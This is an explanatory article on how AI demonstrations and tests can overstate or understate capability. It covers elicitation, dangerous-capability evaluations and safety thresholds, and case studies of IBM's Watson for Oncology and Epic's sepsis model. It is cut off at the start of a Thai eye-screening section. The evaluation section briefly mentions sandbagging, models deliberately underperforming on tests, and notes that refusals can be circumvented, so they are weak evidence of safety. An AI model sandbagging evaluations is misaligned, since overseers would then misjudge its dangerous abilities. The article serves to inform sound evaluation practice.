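# When AI demonstrations overstate real-world competence, and how dangerous-capability evaluations should respond

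## What does it mean to say that an AI system can do something?

Claims about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do rest mostly on demonstrations and tests. A demonstration is a performance staged or selected to show what a system can do. A test measures how many of a fixed set of tasks a system completes. A demonstration can make a system look ready for work that it does unreliably, as happened when IBM took Watson, its quiz-show champion, into cancer care. A weak test can miss abilities that better instructions or tools later bring out. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could contribute to severe harm, such as a biological or computer attack. Missed abilities matter most in these evaluations because developers use the results to decide what precautions a model needs.

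Suppose a company sells an AI agent that checks suppliers' invoices against the original orders, corrects mistakes and schedules payments. In the company's promotional film, the agent processes a messy invoice correctly. Customers find that it handles 50 of every 100 ordinary invoices correctly. A few months later, an engineer connects it to a program that reads scanned tables, and it then handles 65. Whether the agent "can process invoices" depends on who is asking. The film shows that it has done so at least once, but an accountant still has to recheck every payment. The engineer's work suggests that the agent could do more than the first customers saw.

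*Capability* is what a system can achieve on a kind of task under stated conditions of prompting (the instructions it receives), tools, budget and number of attempts. *Deployable competence* is success that holds up on ordinary cases, with ordinary users, at an acceptable rate of failure. The invoice agent has some capability but no deployable competence, unless its customers would accept a high rate of failure. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model's best performance through prompting, tools, larger budgets or further training. Much of that work goes into the *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and lets it take repeated steps.

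Now add a test. A laboratory runs the agent on 100 invoices from a public collection, once as the company first sold it and once with the table reader. The successes per 100 invoices are:

| | Laboratory's test | Customers' offices |
|---|---|---|
| As first sold | 70 | 50 |
| With the table reader | 90 | 65 |

The *deployment gap* is the amount by which results in a test or demonstration exceed results in real use. For the agent as first sold, it is 70 − 50, or 20 points. The *elicitation gap* is the amount by which a test result falls short of what better elicitation would produce. Here it is 90 − 70, also 20 points, and perhaps more, since a cleverer engineer might reach 95. The laboratory's 70 is therefore higher than the agent's result in real use and lower than what the agent could score in the test with more help. Moving across the table changes the invoices and the people, while moving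 down it changes the help that the agent gets, so closing one gap need not close the other. With the table reader attached, the deployment gap grows to 25 points.

*Overclaiming* means asserting more capability than the evidence supports, whether the ability is useful or dangerous. A salesman overclaims if he quotes the figure of 90 to a customer who lacks the table reader, as does a campaigner who cites it as proof that criminals can already automate invoice fraud.

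The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase "evaluation gap" for the difference between performance in pre-release tests and in the real world, and warns that scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, do not reliably predict real behaviour. Readers of published research often cannot tell what test conditions produced a score. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts frame their conclusions as being about "AI" in general. Among papers covering reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. They argue that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is a claim about one test configuration. They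 did not rerun the studies, so the audit does not show how often the conclusions were wrong.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished *competence*, what a system knows, from *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction, and Firestone (2020) applied it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. He starts from the idea that creatures often know more than their behaviour reveals, because something unrelated to the knowledge gets in the way. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" has not forgotten the verb. Babies drop their toys, which could suggest that they don't understand gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists used puppet shows instead, infants stared longer at an object that floated without support than at one resting on a surface,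 which suggests that the floating surprised them.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to talk, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

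Some obstacles are specific to language models. Many models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives text in chunks called tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters, so *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likens the mistake to a limit of perception. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model tested on whether it can track another person's mistaken belief may assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one but be unable to answer in the required format.

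Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the same pair of words to warn against the reverse mistake. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) pointed to chess programs that could beat any human but could not explain to a pupil why a move was good. He also described a program that correctly captioned a photograph of a baby with a stuffed toy, but was useless for telling a robot where to reach to pick the baby up. His 2017 essay on predicting AI made the point a general rule. *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* repeats the rule that when people hear a machine has performed a task, they credit it with the general competence they would expect of a person who performed that task. In a longer extract, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brooks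 attributes the error to habits of judgement that serve people well with one another but transfer badly to other creatures and machines. Later systems can locate the baby, but the warning still applies because it concerns what an onlooker may infer from a single success, however good the machine.

Firestone and Brooks use "competence" differently. Firestone means an underlying ability that may exceed what performance shows, which is close to capability under favourable conditions. Brooks means the range of related abilities that an observer expects and the machine may lack, which is closer to deployable competence. Their arguments are compatible because Firestone is writing about how to interpret failures and Brooks about how to interpret successes. But an evaluator who took only Firestone's lesson could excuse any failure as the result of a superficial obstacle. Nim's case shows that the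 remedy is to remove the obstacle and test again.

### Succeeding when it tries

We still need to specify how much success, and under which conditions, amounts to being able to do something. One philosophical answer, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits to Harding and Sharadin among others, is that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions (a prompt, a set of tools, a method of choosing among possible outputs) under which, across a range of suitable cases, the model's output succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it aims at the task.

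In that sentence, "some set of conditions" prevents a clumsy prompt from counting against the model, and "a range of cases" excludes a lucky success. The clause about aiming at the task, which defines "trying" here, excludes successes that happen by coincidence and implies nothing about a mind or a will. An evaluator can check whether an agent meets this condition by altering the input. If the task is to read an invoice, the agent's answer should change when the amount changes but not when the typeface does. An agent that is reproducing answers memorised from test invoices in its training data will give the old answer after the amount changes.

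The account also separates inability from refusal. Training models to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often they try, and has much less effect on their chance of success when they do. A user who gets around the refusals can therefore recover the ability, so a refusal in a dangerous-capability evaluation is poor evidence that the model is safe. If no prompt could get the model to try, it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried, yet it would seem odd to say that it can do the task. One fix is to also require that some action the model is reasonably likely to take would lead to success.

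The words "some set of conditions" imply that one working set-up is enough to show that a model has a capability, but no number of failures shows that it lacks one, because the next set-up might work. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) reach the same position on practical grounds in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound, since evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the best a model can do. They treat a success as conclusive, which is a little too strong on the conditional account because the model may have memorised the answers. The lower bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test. The invoice agent's 70 is a lower bound for the laboratory's invoices, but it is well above what the first customers got.

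### One success in a hundred attempts

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is a hard case for the conditional account. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of success, from practically impossible to reliably solved, with an unstable region in between that includes a one-in-a-hundred success rate. If the model tried every time, the conditional account implies that it lacks the capability under those conditions. That is the right conclusion for a customer with one invoice and one attempt.

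Quite different models can get the same score of one success in 100 attempts. One model may have refused 99 times and succeeded the one time it tried. Its refusals aren't evidence for or against the capability, and a single trial is too little to show that it is reliable. Another model may have attempted 100 different tasks and solved only one, but it solves that same task every time the test is repeated. That would be a real but very narrow capability.

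Suppose a model has an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, in 100 attempts and above 99% in 500. Someone looking for a way into a computer network usually knows at once when an attempt has worked, and may be able to make 500 attempts. A model that lacks the capability when allowed one attempt has it if the background conditions include 500 attempts and an automatic check. This calculation doesn't hold when the attempts share a cause of failure, such as a fact the model doesn't have, and repeated attempts don't help when a wrong one does damage, as a mistaken payment does. A statement of capability therefore has to include the number of attempts. Evaluators write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds and pass^k for the chance that all k do.

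### The four steps of a capability evaluation

Evaluators can rarely observe the event they are worried about, so they assess it indirectly. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, divides this process into four steps.

1. **Choose a risk measure.** This might be the number of backdoors, or hidden ways in, that a model would insert into a company's code each month. Where the worry is misuse by people, a common choice is *uplift*: how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. A poor choice here is a separate mistake from either gap, and careful testing afterwards will not repair it.

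2. **Build a proxy task.** A *proxy task* is a safer or cheaper task that evaluators test in place of the one that matters. The deployment gap enters here, because a proxy tends to be tidier than the real thing. The error can also run the other way. Barnett and Thiergart point out that real settings may leave room for approaches that the evaluators never thought to test.

3. **Elicit.** Evaluators, often a "red team" that plays the part of the attacker, try to get the highest score they can on the proxy. Whatever they fail to bring out is the elicitation gap. *Sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test, would widen it.

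4. **Extrapolate.** Evaluators use the proxy score to estimate the risk measure, and both errors arrive together. Take someone who knows only that the invoice agent scored 70 in the laboratory and wants to predict how it will do for customers with the table reader. The estimate has to come down for the messier invoices and go up for the better tool. The right answer is 65, which is close to 70 by luck.

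How hard evaluators must work at the third step depends on whose efforts they are trying to simulate. Redwood Research compares the two groups' labour and skill. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outmatches the likely pool of lone terrorists, but not everyone who might tinker with a model after its release. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators might fall short of a state with specialist staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, under which developers should extrapolate their elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers they have in mind. The assessment criticises the framework for giving too little detail about those resources.

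Writers on the subject disagree about what an evaluation's final number means. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on the risk measure in a particular deployment. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's result is a lower bound, which anyone with a better scaffold or more computing power may exceed, and that developers should publish it as one, along with the elicitation conditions. Much of the dispute goes away once developers specify whom the bound applies to. Evidence can support the claim that no lone amateur is likely to get more out of a model with the tools now available, but not the claim that nobody ever will. Even the narrower claim goes out of date as tools improve, so Redwood Research wants developers to repeat their evaluations. A developer can act on a worse result only while the model is still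 on its own servers.

### Safety thresholds

A *safety threshold* is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all tie precautions to capability levels in their published safety frameworks. Most such rules are voluntary. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, many companies have frameworks, but only a limited number of jurisdictions have begun to make risk management a formal requirement. An elicitation gap can make a model that has crossed a threshold appear to be below it. A deployment gap can have the opposite effect and lead to burdensome restrictions on a harmless model. Some frameworks try to avoid discovering a dangerous ability too late by using a "safety buffer", a warning triggered by an easier ability that should appear first. Barnett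 and Thiergart doubt that this will always work, because the easier ability may not appear first, or may appear too shortly before the dangerous one for anyone to act.

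## What happened when Watson went from a quiz show to cancer care?

The invoice agent's deployment gap was easy to calculate because the same system did the same job in the laboratory and in customers' offices. The gap is harder to calculate for IBM's Watson. The system that won a television quiz in 2011 shared a name and some technology with the product IBM later sold to cancer hospitals, but the two arrived at their answers in different ways.

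The quiz was *Jeopardy!*, an American programme in which three contestants compete to respond to clues on almost any subject. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls watching the match on 14 January 2011 at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown, New York, with company executives and major clients in the audience. Watson beat two champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, and the programme aired a month later. IBM had both commercial and scientific reasons for choosing the contest. *Building Watson*, a set of slides from the year before (Ferrucci, 2010), lists relevance to IBM's customers, including those in healthcare, and the hope of finding "the next Deep Blue", a successor to the chess computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997.

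### How the quiz system worked

IBM called the question-answering software DeepQA. The article *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how it handled a clue. The software parsed the sentence and looked for a word that gave the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a clue about chess. It then searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, with no access to the live web, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. At this stage the right answer only needed to be somewhere on the list, and for about 85% of questions it was among the top 250 candidates. A quick filter then cut the list to around 100.

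For each remaining candidate, DeepQA searched again for passages that contained both the candidate and the clue's terms, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the results. One clue was about the recipient of a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, and DeepQA retrieved a passage stating that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A scorer that counts shared words gives Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. A scorer that compares the logical structure of the clue and the passage scores Nixon higher, because he received the pardon. Other scorers checked dates and places. For a clue about someone who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the date checker ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, but kept Cervantes.

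A statistical model, trained on old questions with known answers, combined all these scores into a confidence, an estimate of the chance that the top answer was right. Watson used the confidence and the state of the game to decide whether to buzz in. A correct response earns the clue's dollar value, *v*, and a wrong one loses the same amount. If the chance of being right is *p*, and we ignore the other players, the expected gain from answering is *pv* − (1 − *p*)*v*, or (2*p* − 1)*v*, which is positive whenever *p* is above one half.

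A player who can tell good guesses from bad ones has a large advantage under these rules. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a system that would get 40% of all questions right. If its confidence estimates are uninformative, it will be right 40% of the time however few questions it attempts. If they are perfect and it attempts only the half with the highest confidence, it will be right 80% of the time.

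DeepQA's developers measured success by precision, the share of attempted questions that the system got right. By 2010 DeepQA had a precision of about 85% when it attempted 70% of questions, or roughly 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 passes in every 100 clues. An earlier IBM system, which had been adapted to the quiz for four weeks, correctly answered 13% of a sample of 500 clues. Winners of past games typically answered between 40% and 50% of the clues with a precision of 85% to 95%, and Jennings averaged 62% of the clues with a precision of 92% during his 74-game winning streak. The human figures are not quite comparable with DeepQA's because they cover only the clues on which the winner beat two rivals to the buzzer.

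Before its televised win, Watson was tested on more than 2,000 questions it had not seen. Its engineers wrote that a small number of games does not give a statistically meaningful measure of question-answering ability, and reported that Watson had won 64% of its practice games against former contestants.

The game suited DeepQA well. The answer to most clues was a name or a short phrase that someone had already written down. Past games supplied thousands of clues with undisputed answers for training. Watson could stay silent when its confidence was low, and an error cost it only money. IBM and the programme's producers also agreed to leave out clues that relied on pictures or sound and those that the host had to explain aloud.

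Ferrucci and colleagues also tried DeepQA on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running research competition, which were simpler in form than quiz clues. In 2010 it answered 51% correctly before engineers adapted it and 67% afterwards, close to its accuracy on quiz clues. The method could therefore move to a new subject, provided engineers had suitable components to add and plenty of questions with known answers to retrain it on.

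### From medical trivia to patients

IBM turned to medicine soon after the match. One of the people who helped train Watson in medicine received e-mails and interview requests from around the world, according to slides published by NIST, the US standards agency. Some doctors predicted on their blogs that the computer would soon replace them, and some students wondered whether medical school still made sense. Ferrucci was more cautious, writing in *Happy Anniversary Watson* a year after the win that the move to doctors' offices would take some time and that Watson could never replace a doctor.

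The first medical questions came from another quiz, Doctor's Dilemma, which is run by the American College of Physicians. Its questions look much like *Jeopardy!* clues with a medical vocabulary. One asks for the gene whose mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis (the APC gene). The team had 5,000 such questions. In *Watson*, Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues (2013) set out a plan for turning DeepQA into a system to support clinical decisions. According to the slides, adapting it had three parts: adding medical textbooks and journals to the stored collection, retraining the confidence model on medical questions, and writing new components for medical language. The team then tested the system on 188 unseen questions, again measuring precision on those the system chose to answer.

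Like the game, that test had short factual answers and let Watson pass. Those two features had helped Watson most, and a doctor has neither. Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) pointed out that 80% confidence is enough to risk money on a quiz, but in a diagnosis it leaves a one in five chance that the patient has something else. The medical version therefore listed several possible answers, each with its estimated likelihood.

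Real cases also need a different kind of reasoning than quiz questions do. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with diabetes, failing kidneys, low haemoglobin and red blood cells that look normal. No single document is likely to contain her diagnosis. A doctor has to connect the low haemoglobin to her kidneys, which produce the hormone erythropoietin, and conclude that she probably lacks it. IBM's researchers built a system, also called WatsonPaths, that split such a case into small factual questions, put them to Watson and assembled the answers into a chain of causes. It did better than Watson alone on multiple-choice practice questions for medical exams. Even in these tidy written cases, the component that extracted clinical facts and the links between them found only 65% of those that medical students had marked, and 71% of what it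 extracted was correct.

Hospital records are much messier than examination questions. The team behind the slides could not search a patient's electronic record for a word such as "rash". Doctors pasted the same text into note after note, used inconsistent abbreviations, and left old complaints on the list of current problems. In June 2015, IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reported that the quiz-winning Watson was not really useful in medicine, and that IBM and its partners were building many separate Watsons for different medical jobs. Neil Mehta, a doctor at the Cleveland Clinic, was training one of them to condense patient records into something usable, but said, "We are not there yet."

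### The MD Anderson project

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston set out to use Watson to build its own adviser on cancer treatment. The hospital spent more than three years and $60 million on the project, with much of the money going to outside consultants, before shelving it, according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Scientific American's reprint of a 2017 investigation by the health news outlet STAT. The partnership with IBM ended in February 2017.

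Lynda Chin, who had led the project and left before it collapsed, told the reporters that teaching a machine to read a medical record was "a lot harder than anyone thought". Her team also had to work out how to test whether the adviser was safe and how to fit it into the working day of doctors and nurses. Chin called the shortage of data a showstopper. A hospital might have records of 10,000 lung cancer patients, but the groups quickly become small once researchers divide the patients by how they responded to each drug and what side effects they had.

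The failure is hard to attribute to the technology alone. People inside the hospital alleged overspending and mismanagement, and an audit found that the project had broken purchasing rules under Chin's leadership. Better management might have taken the project further, but it would not have supplied the missing data. IBM replied that Chin's work was separate from Watson for Oncology, the product it sold to other hospitals, and that specialists at another cancer centre had validated that product before release. The two projects were indeed separate, so the $60 million that Watson cost MD Anderson is not evidence about the quality of Watson for Oncology's advice.

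### How Watson for Oncology produced its advice

The other cancer centre was Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, which agreed in 2012 to train a version of Watson to recommend treatments. IBM began selling Watson for Oncology a few years later, mostly in Asia, for $200 to $1,000 per patient. By autumn 2017, more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it, but only two American hospitals had adopted it.

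STAT's reporters sat in on a session to train Watson on bladder cancer, where five IBM engineers met with three oncologists who specialised in surgery, radiation and drugs. The group had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer persists through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients, and the group then considered more chemotherapy combined with radiation. For each situation, the doctors determined Watson's advice by marking every option as green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended), often with no clinical trial to guide them.

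At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details before clicking a button labelled "Ask Watson". The system returned the coloured options with related articles attached. The literature search most resembled the quiz-show method, but according to Scientific American it only supplied background reading for a recommendation that already followed from how doctors had trained Watson. The articles did not always fit the patient. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, sometimes saw Watson recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and cite a study of patients whose cancer had.

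Some users have described a larger role for the software. Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019), in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, report that the candidate treatments came from American national guidelines and Sloan Kettering's database, and that IBM's scoring algorithms ranked them. Because those algorithms are confidential, outsiders can't tell exactly how much of DeepQA survived in the product. On either account, the options came from guidelines and one hospital's practice, whereas the quiz system had to find its own candidates in millions of pages. Watson for Oncology also did not learn from its training which patients had lived longer.

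A product like this could still be useful. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the hospital's influence "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that doctors who rarely see a particular cancer would benefit from the experience of those who see it often. But IBM's staff made larger claims. A sales representative spoke of Watson finding "even new approaches" to treatment. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's health division, denied that relying on one hospital created any bias, saying the large amount of data removed it. IBM later explained that she had been talking about Watson in general.

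### The internal documents

In the summer of 2017 Andrew Norden, then the division's deputy chief health officer, gave two internal presentations on the product's problems. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) made their contents public. He reported that IBM's own medical specialists and its customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man who had lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. Sloan Kettering said it believed the case came from system testing and did not involve a real patient.

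Norden blamed much of the trouble on the training. One or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using patient cases they had invented. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were needed. Meanwhile, IBM was telling customers on its website that the product compared each patient with "thousands of historical cases".

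Sloan Kettering said in its defence that the developers had begun with real past cases in 2014, and that IBM had then found hypothetical ones more suitable because standards of care change quickly and old cases don't reflect the newest treatments. This is a fair point, since a specialist can write a case today that reflects a trial published last month. The reporters who watched the bladder cancer session also learned that later sessions would use real patients, so the hypothetical cases may not have been all of the training. But the value of hypothetical cases depends on how closely they resemble the patients who later arrive, and Jonathan Chen, a medical informatics researcher at Stanford, told STAT that he would want to see that resemblance validated.

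IBM answered that it had issued 11 software releases in the previous year and had added national guidelines for several cancers. According to Healthcare Dive, IBM also said the product had supported the care of 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. The documents don't mention harm to any patient. Healthcare Dive restated this as a claim that no patients had died from the advice, which is stronger than what STAT reported. Doctors may have spotted the bad recommendations and ignored them, but IBM had not completed any study that would have counted injuries. The documents show that the product gave dangerous advice, but not how often.

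In his presentations, Norden also described IBM's published studies comparing Watson's advice with doctors' decisions as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely", and warned that a rigorous study could embarrass the company now that the product was on sale. In an interview for the 2017 investigation, he had defended selling Watson without a clinical trial, arguing that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes.

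### What agreement with doctors measures

The studies that Norden criticised all have much the same design. Researchers enter patients' cases into Watson for Oncology and count how often its advice matches the treatment chosen by the hospital's own doctors, usually a team of specialists. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine such studies with 2,463 patients from China, South Korea and India. The doctors' choice matched an option that Watson marked "recommended" for 52.74% of patients. In the eight studies where options marked "for consideration" could also be counted, agreement was 81.52% with both categories included.

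*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026), a later review of 26 studies of Watson for Oncology, found even wider variation, with match rates from 23.2% to 95.83%. The highest rate comes from just 24 women with ovarian cancer, of whom 23 matched. The 23.2% comes from 95 breast cancer patients in South Korea, but the review also lists a lower rate of 11.9%, from a group of 42 Chinese patients with stomach cancer, of whom only five matched.

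Much of the variation depends on what the researchers counted as a match.

| Patients | Number | "Recommended" only | With "for consideration" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven pooled studies, various cancers | 1,738 | 55.2% | 84.1% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Breast cancer, India | 638 | 62% | 93% | Wu and colleagues |
| Lung cancer, China | 310 | 34.5% | 85.2% | Wu and colleagues |
| Bowel cancer, South Korea | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% | Kim and colleagues |
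| Breast cancer that had spread, China | 102 | 17.7% | 27.5% | Wu and colleagues |

A longer list of acceptable options is easier to match. The agreement rate also depends on which patients the researchers leave out. One Chinese lung cancer study in the pooled analysis reported 65.8% agreement among 149 patients, after excluding 33 whose cases Watson did not support. Counting those 33 as mismatches lowers agreement to about 54%.

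Local conditions can greatly change how often Watson and doctors agree, even when the software stays the same. The same lung cancer researchers estimated that agreement would have risen from 65.8% to 93.2% if Watson had offered two drugs that Chinese doctors commonly use. In South Korea, agreement on advanced bowel cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after the national insurer began paying for a newer class of drugs, because doctors switched to the new drugs while Watson kept recommending the old ones.

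Doctors and Watson can also disagree without either being wrong. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the Korean doctors' choices complied with American guidelines for 97.1% of patients, yet matched Watson's top category for fewer than half. The guidelines allow several treatments for the same patient, and the doctors and the software ranked them differently. Kim and colleagues state that agreement does not represent a clinical benefit such as longer survival.

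The average medical benefit per patient is *d* × *g*, where *d* is the share of patients whose treatment changes because of Watson's advice and *g* is the average improvement in those patients' health, which is negative if the advice makes them worse off. If Watson would have agreed with the doctors anyway in 90% of cases, *d* is at most 10%. The study provides no information about *g*, not even whether it is positive. A system that always agreed with the doctors would not change anyone's treatment, though it might save time. In one study in the pooled analysis, the saving was 8.2 minutes per case.

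An American study of 88 breast cancer cases, included in Wu and colleagues' review, gives some idea of *d*. Breast cancer experts agreed with Watson in 80.8% of cases whether or not they had seen its advice. Among doctors new to breast cancer, agreement rose from 62.5% without the advice to 87.9% with it. Since the experts mostly agreed with Watson independently, the advice probably moved the less experienced doctors closer to expert opinion, which is the strongest evidence in Watson's favor in any of these studies. The rise also means that when doctors see the advice before they decide, their agreement with Watson is partly an effect of the advice.

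A few studies looked at survival. In one group of 235 Chinese patients with stomach cancer, those whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the rest. Two studies of bowel cancer found a similar pattern. But the patients were not randomly assigned to matching or non-matching treatment. Wu and colleagues note that patients with advanced bowel cancer died sooner and were less likely to receive matching treatment, so the stage of the disease could explain the difference.

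Watson's advice may have mattered most in hospitals with no cancer specialists, where an agreement study is impossible. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia was one, and its general doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to a manager whose company owned most of the hospital. Its patients might have gained a great deal from Sloan Kettering's experience, but they also had the least protection against a recommendation like the one for bevacizumab, because nobody on the staff had the training to question it.

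### What the win had shown, and what buyers inferred

The quiz win had shown that a computer could find short factual answers in a large body of text, judge which were probably right, and do both quickly enough to beat the best human players. The quiz did not test whether it could read a patient's record, choose between treatments when trials are lacking, or keep up with changes in practice.

Many people still took Watson's quiz-show win as evidence that it would be good at medicine. CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, introduced Watson as the computer that had beaten two trivia champions and asked whether patients should trust a machine with "a seemingly infinite amount of medical knowledge" or an experienced clinician. At Jupiter Medical Center, the head of thoracic oncology told patients that Watson gave them "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey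 hospital group believed that its database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best. Watson's advice actually came from a couple of dozen doctors at one hospital in New York. Their mistake fits Brooks's rule about judging a machine's success as if it were a person's. A person who had memorised a medical library and could beat Jennings to the answer would probably also make a good consultant.

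Some hospitals were more sceptical. One doctor at Jupiter told IBM that the product was no use for most cases and that the hospital had bought it "for marketing", hoping that the company would eventually achieve its vision. Oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen compared Watson's advice with their own decisions before deciding whether to buy it. The two agreed in about 33% of cases, and the oncologists thought that the system gave too much weight to American studies. They concluded that the product would not fit their practice as it stood and did not buy it, although the comparison did not measure whether patients would have lived longer under Watson's advice or their own.

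## Do impressive AI demonstrations usually fail in use?

Nobody knows how often impressive AI demonstrations fail in use. Watson became notorious because it disappointed people after a very public success, and most of the other famous failures became famous in the same way. Reporters and researchers have less reason to follow up a product that quietly works, or one that its maker drops before anyone buys it. To calculate a failure rate, someone would have to list a set of demonstrations in advance and then find out what became of each, and the well-known cases weren't chosen that way. The well-known successes are a selected sample too, since companies publicise them. The cases can still show how a promising system comes to fail and what was different when one didn't.

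### A warning system for sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model raised an alert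 in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). About one alert in eight was correct. Doctors most need a warning when they have not yet given antibiotics, but the model caught only 183 patients whose antibiotics were late.

Epic calculated its model's accuracy correctly, but on a proxy task. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the company identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a doctor had acted. Epic's proxy task was therefore to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, whereas hospitals wanted warnings of sepsis that doctors had not recognised. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which are a sign that a doctor already suspects an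 infection. When Michigan researchers later restricted the model to data from before any treatment or test, its accuracy was no better than a coin toss, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

The Michigan result came from only one health system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that scores in outside tests of the same model ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, which matches Epic's best figure.

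Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025, with the old model running in the background for comparison.

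| AUC | Epic's own figures | Michigan, 2018–19 | Four health systems, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second model | 0.83–0.86 | – | 0.82–0.92 |

The second model roughly matched its developer's claims. Its AUC was 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, a check on which the first model had done poorly. All four health systems had tuned the model, so the results don't apply to hospitals that don't tune it.

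Good ranking still left staff with many false alarms. With the alert level set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. To find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. Whether that is good enough to deploy depends on how many false alarms a ward can handle. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

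### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetic patients and only 200 retina specialists, so nurses photographed patients' eyes and waited up to ten weeks for a specialist to read the pictures. Google had a model that could detect the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it in 11 clinics and interviewed them for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*.

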